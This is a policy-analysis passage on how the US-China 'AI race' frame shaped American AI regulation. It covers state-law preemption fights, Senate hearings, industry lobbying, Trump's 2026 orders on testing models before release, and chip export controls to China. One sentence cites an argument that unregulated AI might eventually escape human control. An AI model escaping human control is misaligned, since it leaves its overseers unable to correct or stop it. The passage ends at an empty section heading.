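1. **A speaker names a threat.** The speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that something precious, such as the nation, may not survive unless people act at once.
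2. **An audience accepts the claim.** Until this happens, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".
3. **Exceptional measures follow.** The audience tolerates steps that it would normally resist, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of ordinary rules.

For Buzan and colleagues, the last step requires only that an audience be willing to tolerate emergency measures. The government need not take any. They also leave aside whether the threat is real. People can securitise an imaginary danger and ignore a real one, so showing that officials have securitised AI does not show that they are wrong.

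In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks use this theory to separate terms that writers on AI often treat as interchangeable. "AI race" and "AI competition" describe a contest, which might be purely commercial. "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" present the other country as an external threat, and "cold war" adds military imagery and a comparison with the Soviet Union. A politician can therefore talk about an AI race without securitising anything, as long as she does not also claim that losing would be a national disaster.

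### The campaign against state AI laws

Each American state can pass its own AI laws, but many technology companies would prefer a single, light set of national rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. The same month, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". This was a securitising move because the speakers named a threat (a Chinese victory), what it endangered (American leadership) and a reason for urgency (state laws would slow companies down during the race).

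In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The earlier House vote is weak evidence that members accepted the argument about China, because they were voting on a whole budget and some may have paid little attention to the AI clause. The Senate vote is also hard to interpret, because senators could have believed everything Cruz and others told them about China and still wanted their states to be able to protect children or musicians from misuse of AI.

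Later that month the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Its first line places the United States in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for the government to discourage state AI regulation, remove other regulatory barriers, build infrastructure faster and buy more AI, especially for the Defense Department. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatened states over their AI laws. Congress had refused to pass such a measure, so he used powers that did not require its consent.

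The case fits the theory only in part. The move failed if its audience was Congress and succeeded if its audience was the White House, but the White House was also one of the speakers. The measures are not clearly exceptional either, since federal law often overrides state law, though Abiri calls the proposed ten-year ban unprecedented. By May 2026 the administration's commitment to its own order also looked uncertain. The news site Semafor reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the White House had given OpenAI approval to press for state-level regulation.

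The administration wanted governments to use less of their power over AI companies, although emergency measures usually give a government more power over companies and citizens. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI had invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make companies share safety test results if their systems were powerful enough. Both administrations treated AI as a matter of national security, but they reached opposite conclusions about testing it.

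### Research on the "AI cold war"

He and Heeks searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the phrase "AI cold war" and kept 62 publications on the United States and China from 2024 or earlier. Policy documents that used the phrase were too numerous to search systematically, so they focused on those from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They then grouped the arguments into themes and compared them.

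They trace the phrase to an October 2018 *Wired* article. Many of the publications accept it and treat AI as a security matter because the same system often has both civilian and military uses, software spreads across borders more easily than missiles do, nobody yet knows what AI will be able to do, and armies are investing heavily in it. Michael Horowitz, a scholar they cite, warned that the United States might take its military superiority for granted, as the Royal Navy did when aircraft carriers arrived.

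Other publications criticise the phrase. Some argue that it exaggerates Chinese strength, noting that American organisations had produced 61 notable machine-learning models and Chinese ones 15. They compare this with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that did not exist. Some argue that it serves technology companies and defence contractors. Others describe the harm it does, such as suspicion of Chinese American scientists, less cooperation on AI rules, and pressure on other countries to choose a side.

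The review is useful for learning the arguments but is weak evidence of how common or influential the frame is. He and Heeks selected publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", so they mostly found writers who thought it worth defending or attacking, and would have missed officials who have never thought of AI in these terms. Some of the evidence that the frame is exaggerated is also dated. As He and Heeks acknowledge, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that performed about as well as some leading American ones.

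In the literature that He and Heeks review, companies and security agencies do most of the securitising in the United States, while in China the central government does it, to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Heeks's finding qualifies this claim, but both can be true if Beijing presents AI in general as vital to the nation without presenting superintelligence as the prize.

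### "AI nationalism" in the Senate

Congressional hearings are one of the few places where companies and lawmakers discuss AI with each other on the record. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six AI oversight hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded the testimony in passages of about three lines and grouped the passages into themes.

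Speakers often assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building technology that promoted the country's culture, values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism". The investor Ian Hogarth coined the term in a 2018 essay to describe AI's part in raising tensions between countries, and Leach extends it to any suggestion that the technology embodies national ideals. A company can therefore use AI nationalism in an argument about domestic law, by presenting a regulation as foreign.

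Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and warned senators against adopting Chinese-style rules. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia asked senators to weigh national security against "preserving the U.S. lead", although people who speak of an AI race usually treat the two as the same. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that would strengthen democracy and open markets.

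These beliefs support one another. If nobody can stop AI, the only question left is who will build it, and nationalists answer that their own country should. Leach also points out that the industry's argument is inconsistent, since witnesses described AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that regulation might stall it. A defender could reply that the two claims are compatible, because AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does, but Congress could cause that to happen outside the United States.

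Leach argues that industry supplied these ideas and senators took them up, but the evidence for that order is thin. Coons made his remark at the first hearing, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth, according to Leach's list of witnesses. Two industry witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM, spoke at the first hearing, but the passages Leach quotes from them on this theme are about innovation and small companies. Senators had also been hearing about China from many other people for years.

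The industry's dominance of the hearings is also less clear than Leach suggests. In one place Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but with 21 witnesses, ten would be just under half. The study gives examples of each belief but doesn't count how often each came up, so a reader cannot tell how much of the testimony expressed AI nationalism.

### What an extra month is worth

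Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the move from "we are in a race" to "we should regulate less". He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that even a short delay harms national security more than any safety rule could help it. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security is what matters, and asks whether deregulation would improve it.

Suppose a safety review delays a model by d months, each month of lead is worth v, and the review lowers the probability of a catastrophe with harm D by r. The review is worth having if rD is greater than vd. If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100 months of lead, a one-month review is worth having if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, and a three-month review if it lowers it by more than three. Someone who believes in the Regulation Sacrifice has to think that vd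 is greater than rD for every rule anyone might propose.

Abiri disputes each part of this. He argues that v is small because leads do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He argues that d is often small or even negative, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and well-designed ones can speed up innovation. He also argues that rD is large, because unregulated AI would help enemies spread disinformation and build biological weapons, and might eventually escape human control.

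Abiri's argument about leads depends on whether the first to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. A lead that disappears within a year is worth little if AI improves gradually. But if being first is decisive, a two-month lead at the right moment could be worth more than anything else, and a small gap makes delay more dangerous. Aschenbrenner bases his case for racing on decisive advantage, so he could accept Abiri's figures and still reject his conclusion.

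The evidence on how regulation affects innovation is also indirect. Abiri notes that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and an AI company waiting for a government laboratory to test its model is in a different position from a car maker redesigning an engine. Even if regulation always slowed companies somewhat, that would not justify the Regulation Sacrifice. Its supporters would still have to show that the harm from delay outweighed the safety benefits, and they often cite China instead of making that comparison.

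### Who makes the argument, and what they ask for

*When the Chips Are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and Liu, traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to advance its policy aims. Liu presented much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Liu follows the argument through advertisements, industry papers and testimony, and notes what the speakers wanted at the time. The account starts in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and American technology and defence circles took notice.

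| Year | Who cited China | What they were asking for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI, with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt as chair | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
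| 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| 2024 | A campaign that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for | The defeat of a California bill on AI safety |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a newspaper advertisement addressed to Trump | A five-point plan to win the "AI war" |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the AI Action Plan | New data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

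In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. The proposals covered both copyright law and electricity supply, which have little in common apart from OpenAI's interest in them. This suggests that the company chose its arguments to suit its audience. That does not make the arguments false, since a company that really feared China would also want electricity and data.

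The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that American AI firms benefit greatly from the idea of an arms race because it ties their profits to national security and so wins them government support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the industry's lobbying with earlier cases, studied by the political scientist Jack Snyder, in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies also know more than officials do about what their systems can do and how soon a rival might catch up, so officials may struggle to check the companies' claims.

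People outside the companies also promoted the frame. Several who had worked at the national commission or at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later helped design the Biden administration's chip controls. Liu also names the research organisation RAND and the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funded both RAND and the Georgetown centre, among those who appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. Many of these people worried mainly about catastrophic risks from AI. Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. So the frame had at least two sets of promoters, some seeking contracts and light regulation and others afraid of what a hostile government might do with very powerful AI.

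### Use of an argument and its effect

A record of who said what can show that people used the nationalist frame. To show that the frame changed a decision, a researcher also needs a reason to think the decision would have been different without it.

Nationalist framing seems to have failed in the first case in the table. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and one of them later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that anyone in Washington can get something done by attaching the word China to it. The official's reaction, and the Senate's vote to let states keep regulating AI, suggest that this is an exaggeration.

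California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The website of the campaign against the bill warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. But his veto message mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The industry had many arguments against the bill and many ways to press them, so we cannot infer from the veto how much the China argument contributed.

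Spending is similarly ambiguous evidence of corporate influence. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Scale AI and Palantir were urging it to spend more to counter China. AI systems also improved greatly in those years, so the Pentagon might have asked for more money without the companies' urging.

The Biden administration's concern about China has better support. According to Liu, the account of private conversations with Biden's senior officials, mentioned in the first section, comes from Axios reporters. They spoke to the officials on background, meaning that they could not name them. What officials say on background is a little closer to what they think than what they say in public speeches. But these officials were still talking to journalists about their own record. Their fear of China also may not have come from lobbyists.

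### The executive order of May 2026

The best-documented case began with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that banks and officials feared what hackers might do with it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports, the White House drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government their most advanced models 14 to 90 days before release. Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign it on 21 May, but called off the signing hours before the ceremony.

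When Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). According to Semafor's sources, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from staff in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for this, the business news site PYMNTS reported.

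Sacks was Trump's AI adviser until March. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks believes regulation would make the United States fall behind China in a potentially existential race. He reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would come to work like a licence, slowing the release of new models, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Earlier that week, he had reportedly told officials that he would not oppose the plan.

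Trump himself cited China when he explained his decision, which is stronger evidence than a lobbyist's advertisement. But *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also fighting over who would run the testing, and some people in the industry asked why the Treasury had a leading role. If Trump disliked the order anyway, the lead over China may have been the most presentable of several reasons.

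Between the invitation and the cancellation, other people had spoken to the president, but China had done nothing to prompt the change of plan. A model of the United States as a single actor responding to a rival would not predict this, while Allison's account of officials bargaining with unequal power fits it well. The case is weaker evidence against the idea that aims are stable, because Trump may have wanted to stay ahead of China throughout. Sacks may have changed only Trump's belief about whether testing would threaten that lead.

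By 2 June, Trump had replaced the cancelled order with one that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The administration still accepted testing, but with a maximum wait one-third as long as in the draft. If the argument about China had any effect, it delayed the policy by less than two weeks and perhaps shortened the wait. The companies' objections about delay could have led to the same compromise without any mention of China.

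In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown to make AI safer. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump rejected it because he saw AI leadership as central to the contest with China. Altman had cited the race with China when asking for money in 2017, and Amodei had cited it to argue for chip controls. Trump kept using the argument against them when they wanted to slow down, so it no longer depended on their support. We would expect this if officials had come to believe the argument, but also if Trump disliked regulation for other reasons and found the argument useful.

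### What voters think

Buzan and colleagues do not specify who the audience has to be, and many accounts of nationalism assume it is the public. The day after Trump cancelled the signing, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters in which 79 per cent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release.

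The poll comes from an AI safety campaign group, and Kahn's report of it gives no sample size. The two questions he reports also omit Sacks's concern, so they do not show whether people who favour testing would change their minds if they thought it would help China. The higher figure for national security suggests that voters can take security as a reason for regulation as readily as a reason against it. But one question was about testing and the other about blocking, so the difference between the figures does not measure the effect of the wording.

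An experiment could measure how warnings about China affect public support for testing AI models. Researchers would ask one random group whether the government should test the models, and ask another the same question after telling them that China might overtake the United States. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 79 per cent, chance could easily produce a gap of three points, so the researchers would need a gap of about four to be confident of a real effect. The warning would have to lower support by almost 30 points to turn the majority against testing. A second version, warning of Chinese cyberattacks instead, would show whether mentioning China matters more than the kind of threat.

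Public opinion may not have mattered much in May 2026, when a few people who could phone the president stopped an order that most of his party's voters appeared to favour in principle. If a frame only has to persuade the president and his advisers, it could decide policy even if an experiment found that it had no effect on voters. Voters may have mattered more in June, when Trump accepted a version of the order, but the worries of banks and his own security officials would also explain that.

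### Sincere believers and rival firms

Lobbyists can sincerely believe the arguments they make. Liu accepts that some advocates of the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and He and Heeks report that some of its critics agree. People also tend to believe what suits them, so a chief executive may fear China and profit from saying so without noticing any conflict. Her sincerity often makes little difference to policy, since officials hear the same argument either way. But it helps predict what she will do, because a sincere believer should keep making the argument when it hurts her business. Anthropic's support for strict chip controls is not a clear test of sincerity, since the controls hold back its Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese state.

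Chinese capability also gives the nationalist frame some basis in fact. Abiri uses the narrowing gap to argue against racing, while supporters of racing see it as the reason to race. China's army has been moving towards what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, and the 2017 plan stated Beijing's ambition to lead. This evidence doesn't establish how accurate the American picture of China's aims is, and lobbyists can exaggerate a real threat, as happened with Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s.

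The AI industry disagrees about which policies should follow from the nationalist frame, and this is the biggest difficulty for the view that the frame is a tool of industry. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the May 2026 order, while the heads of Meta and xAI reportedly worked against it. On exports, Amodei argues that America must keep advanced chips from China in order to win. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks takes a similar view, and defines victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese.

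Part of the disagreement is over what "winning" the race means. Those who expect AGI soon want to reach it first, so denying chips to the rival makes sense to them. Several officials in the Trump administration doubt that AGI is close, and they measure success by how widely other countries adopt American products. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's new priority as exporting an American "AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models around the world.

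The frame still has some influence when everyone uses it, because each side must show that its policy would beat China. This disadvantages anyone who argues on other grounds, such as the safety of users or an agreement with Beijing. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 said that the first line of the Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails there. But the frame can support both selling chips to China and withholding them, so it cannot explain why a government does one or the other.

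## United States chip exports to China, 2022 to 2026

American officials have cited the race with China both when withholding AI chips and when allowing their sale. Between October 2022 and November 2026 they barred Chinese companies from the best chips, stopped and restarted sales of a weaker one, agreed to allow sales of a much stronger one for a fee, and then moved against data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese customers. The rival and the technology stayed the same, and officials kept saying they wanted to protect the American lead. The policy is therefore a good test of whether a government's aim changed or only its means.

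Officials, like the AI companies, have used "winning" to mean two things. One is denial, or keeping China's computing power as far below America's as possible. The other is diffusion, or getting the rest of the world to build on American chips and software. The two goals conflict most over sales to China, which increase both American market share and Chinese computing power. Sales to a company in Brazil, for example, spread American technology without helping China, unless someone passes the chips on.

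### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new principle for export controls. The government had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain technologies, an approach that Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called a "sliding scale". He said it would now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips, because so much else depended on them and China was determined to overtake the United States. He also said that sanctions imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers, and had shown that export controls could weaken an adversary over time.

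He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the national commission on AI. The commission had asked for tighter controls the year before.

Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules, acted on the new principle. Under the rules described in its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a licence to send China powerful AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or equipment for making advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned chip factories and decide on those for foreign-owned factories case by case. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) linked the rules to Sullivan's speech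 and called them a new approach to "technology containment".

BIS gave a narrower reason than Sullivan had. Its head, Alan Estevez, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services, and the bureau cited concerns about nuclear and other weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Both reasons supported the October rules, but they could lead to different decisions about other sales. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would block chip sales to a Chinese film studio, while one worried only about the army might allow them.

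Sullivan's announcement can be read as a new interest or a new strategy, depending on how we describe the old interest. Under the sliding scale, once the United States was two generations ahead, it preferred more sales to a longer lead. From 2022 it preferred the longer lead. If the size of the lead is part of what the government wants, its ranking of outcomes had changed. Sullivan attributed the shift to a different "strategic environment", which would make it a new strategy for an old aim.

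Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that fell just under the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The 2023 rule also barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether that covered renting out the chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese companies.

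### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, capped sales to about 120 countries, and exempted 18 allies. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* gives its purpose as building "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion" of AI and chips. The rule thus pursued both kinds of winning, since it aimed to spread American technology on terms that kept it from leaking to China. Biden's security officials pressed for the rule, and Nvidia publicly attacked it within hours.

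The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with it. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) also quotes the burden on companies and damage to relations with other countries as reasons. None of these reasons involved new information about China. Commerce promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" in the rule's place, so the idea of winning now leaned towards spreading American AI technology abroad. The BIS announcement also promised stronger controls on chips, which suggests that officials wanted people to see the withdrawal as a better route to the old goal.

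BIS offered no replacement for eighteen months. During that time Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in other countries.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025, a month before the withdrawal, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia disclosed this to investors, along with an expected charge of up to $5.5 billion. The official reason was a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, so in this case the government took winning to mean denying China the chips.

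In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences after all. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pressed for this and had recently met Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for diffusion inside China, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. But he also said that the sales were part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the earlier restriction as a negotiating chip. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

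On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell its H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would take 25 per cent. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by total processing performance, the measure BIS uses. Trump said that he would protect national security, support American jobs and keep the American lead in AI, and he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Bloomberg reported that officials had judged the risk acceptable because Huawei, China's leading chip designer, already sold systems of comparable performance. In January 2026 BIS changed its policy from normally refusing licences for these sales to considering them case by case. In this decision, winning meant keeping Chinese customers on American products while staying a generation ahead of them and raising some revenue for the government.

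### The rule on rented chips

BIS filed the rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the data centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in about twenty other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch equated this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A data centre that already rents out more than the limit has 90 days to get a licence.

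BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) identifies the danger as Chinese use of American computing power to train models for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The document uses the term "Super Intelligence" for existing AI, as a Trump executive order requires. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The separate control on data centres does not cover the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

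In its press release, BIS (2026) combined both kinds of winning, promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security. According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its publication. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Members of Congress had also wanted such a measure, and the House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

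The new rule formally ended the diffusion rule but brought back part of its purpose. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), more targeted controls have replaced the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. Another law-firm briefing, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), names the new rule after the old one.

### The Treasury and Commerce departments

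The rule grew out of a dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Commerce had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies. The case became a scandal in November 2026, when newspapers reported on Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

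On 13 November Bessent complained on television that Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American exports. He said the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had supported the listing for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". The Associated Press, in *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), called this an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member.

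There are conflicting accounts of how the Commerce Department handled Megaspeed. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, Bessent confronted Lutnick about the company in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, and Lutnick replied that he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson said that no such conversation took place. Curi and Caputo's sources also claimed that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts to act against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Trump lent this some support on 16 November, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said that he understood both sides. The *New York Times* reported instead that a Commerce official had stopped the investigation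 after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the investigation denied this to the Associated Press.

Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six linked companies on 23 November, the same day Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive. These were its first additions to the blacklist since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The government had held off listing the Chinese companies DeepSeek and CXMT.

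The quarrel only partly matches the two meanings of winning. Bessent argued for denial, saying that leaked chips gave China an advantage, but Lutnick, if the reports about him are right, was protecting a trade truce rather than the spread of American technology. The departments' positions are not fixed either, since Bessent himself had treated the H20 as something to bargain with in 2025. The limit Bessent wanted to defend is also unclear. Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026) quotes him as saying that Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, but Trump had approved the H200, which has the same processing power and more memory.

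### Four explanations

Explanations of these reversals differ over what changed between one step and the next, and a simple comparison helps to separate them. Suppose a government is deciding whether to refuse to sell chips to its rival. Let L be the damage to the government's lead if the rival gets all the computing power these chips would provide. Let s be the share of that power the rival could get anyway, by making its own chips or renting them. Let R be the income from selling, and let A be the harm from pushing the rival to build its own chip industry. Refusing is better if (1 − s)L is greater than R + A.

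If L is 10 and R and A are 2 each, the government refuses to sell as long as s is below 0.6. If Chinese chipmakers improve and s rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the government starts selling because relative power has changed, although it wants the same things as before. If s was 0.7 all along and officials have only now found out, they start selling because they have learned from evidence. A new president who cares twice as much about the income will sell whenever s is above 0.4. At 0.5, he would sell where his predecessor would refuse, even if they agreed on every fact. Commercial pressure could raise the weight on R in the same way.

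| Step | Relative power | Learning from evidence | Change of government or faction | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: controls begin | Partly fits | Fits: lessons from Russia | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| January 2025: diffusion rule | Weak fit | Fits: chips had moved to third countries | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| April 2025: H20 sales stop | Fits: China's models had improved | Possible | Weak fit | Does not fit |
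| May 2025: diffusion rule withdrawn | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| July 2025: H20 sales resume | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| December 2025: H200 approved | Fits if Huawei had caught up | Fits if officials had misjudged Huawei | Partly fits | Fits |
| November 2026: rented chips | Weak fit | Fits, but late | Fits: Treasury took over | Does not fit, unless Nvidia had lost influence |

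If relative power drove the policy, controls should tighten when China's AI models catch up and loosen when its chipmakers do, because withholding chips that China can make itself achieves little. The government stopped H20 sales about three months after DeepSeek's success showed how far Chinese models had come, and it approved the H200 when officials thought Huawei's products were comparable. But it resumed H20 sales only three months after stopping them, too soon for the balance to have changed much. The 2026 rule also fits this explanation poorly. If Huawei was strong enough in December 2025 to make selling the H200 harmless, renting out similar American chips should have mattered even less eleven months later. In its press release, BIS justified the rule by citing advances in cloud computing that had made remote access easier, not changes in China's own chips. The relative-power explanation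 can be made to fit any of these decisions if an analyst chooses afterwards which kind of Chinese progress counts.

If learning explains the changes, each should follow new information, and the government should not reverse itself until it learns something else. The changes from 2022 to January 2025 fit this well, since companies found ways around each rule and BIS closed them. The content of the 2026 rule also fits, because it targets the trade that had grown up in Southeast Asia, but its timing does not. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the diffusion rule had limited how many chips most third countries could buy. Trump's officials removed those limits in May 2025, when the problem was already visible, and took eighteen months to act on it, doing so a few days after a scandal made it embarrassing.

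If the change of government explained the policy, there would be a break in January 2025 and consistency before and after it. The withdrawal of the diffusion rule and the enthusiasm for spreading an American "technology stack" look like such a break. But Sullivan dropped the sliding scale halfway through Biden's term, and Trump's government stopped H20 sales, restarted them and later restricted rented chips. A struggle between factions explains this better. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the 2026 rule after Commerce had resisted acting on Megaspeed, and Sacks, who had favoured selling chips, had left his post in March. This fits Allison's account of bargaining inside governments. However, the explanation works only if analysts can identify the factions and their strength before the decision. Otherwise "the denial faction won" only means that the government chose denial.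 Bessent's different positions in 2025 and 2026 show how easily analysts could infer the factions from the outcome instead.

If commercial pressure shapes the rules, they should loosen after companies lobby, especially when those companies stand to lose existing sales. The H20 reversal is the best example, because Nvidia faced a large loss, chief executive Jensen Huang went to the president, and the rules changed. Nvidia had also campaigned against the diffusion rule. The fees gave the government its own financial stake in the trade. Yet Nvidia failed to prevent the controls of 2022 and 2023, the stop in April 2025 or the 2026 rule. The 2026 rule came just after Huang resigned in a scandal, so Nvidia may have temporarily lost its influence. Huang has since returned to his job, so this explanation can be tested after comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027. If lobbying is what matters,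 BIS can be expected to soften the rule or grant licences generously over the following months. Commercial influence might also explain the exemptions for American-owned companies and for recommendation systems, although recommendation systems may simply be less dangerous, as BIS argues.

None of the four covers the trade truce with Beijing, which was a recurring consideration. The truce was part of the official explanation for restarting H20 sales and part of the reported reason for sparing Megaspeed. In the formula's terms, refusing to sell sometimes had an additional downside, which depended on how China would respond.

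### Did the aim ever change?

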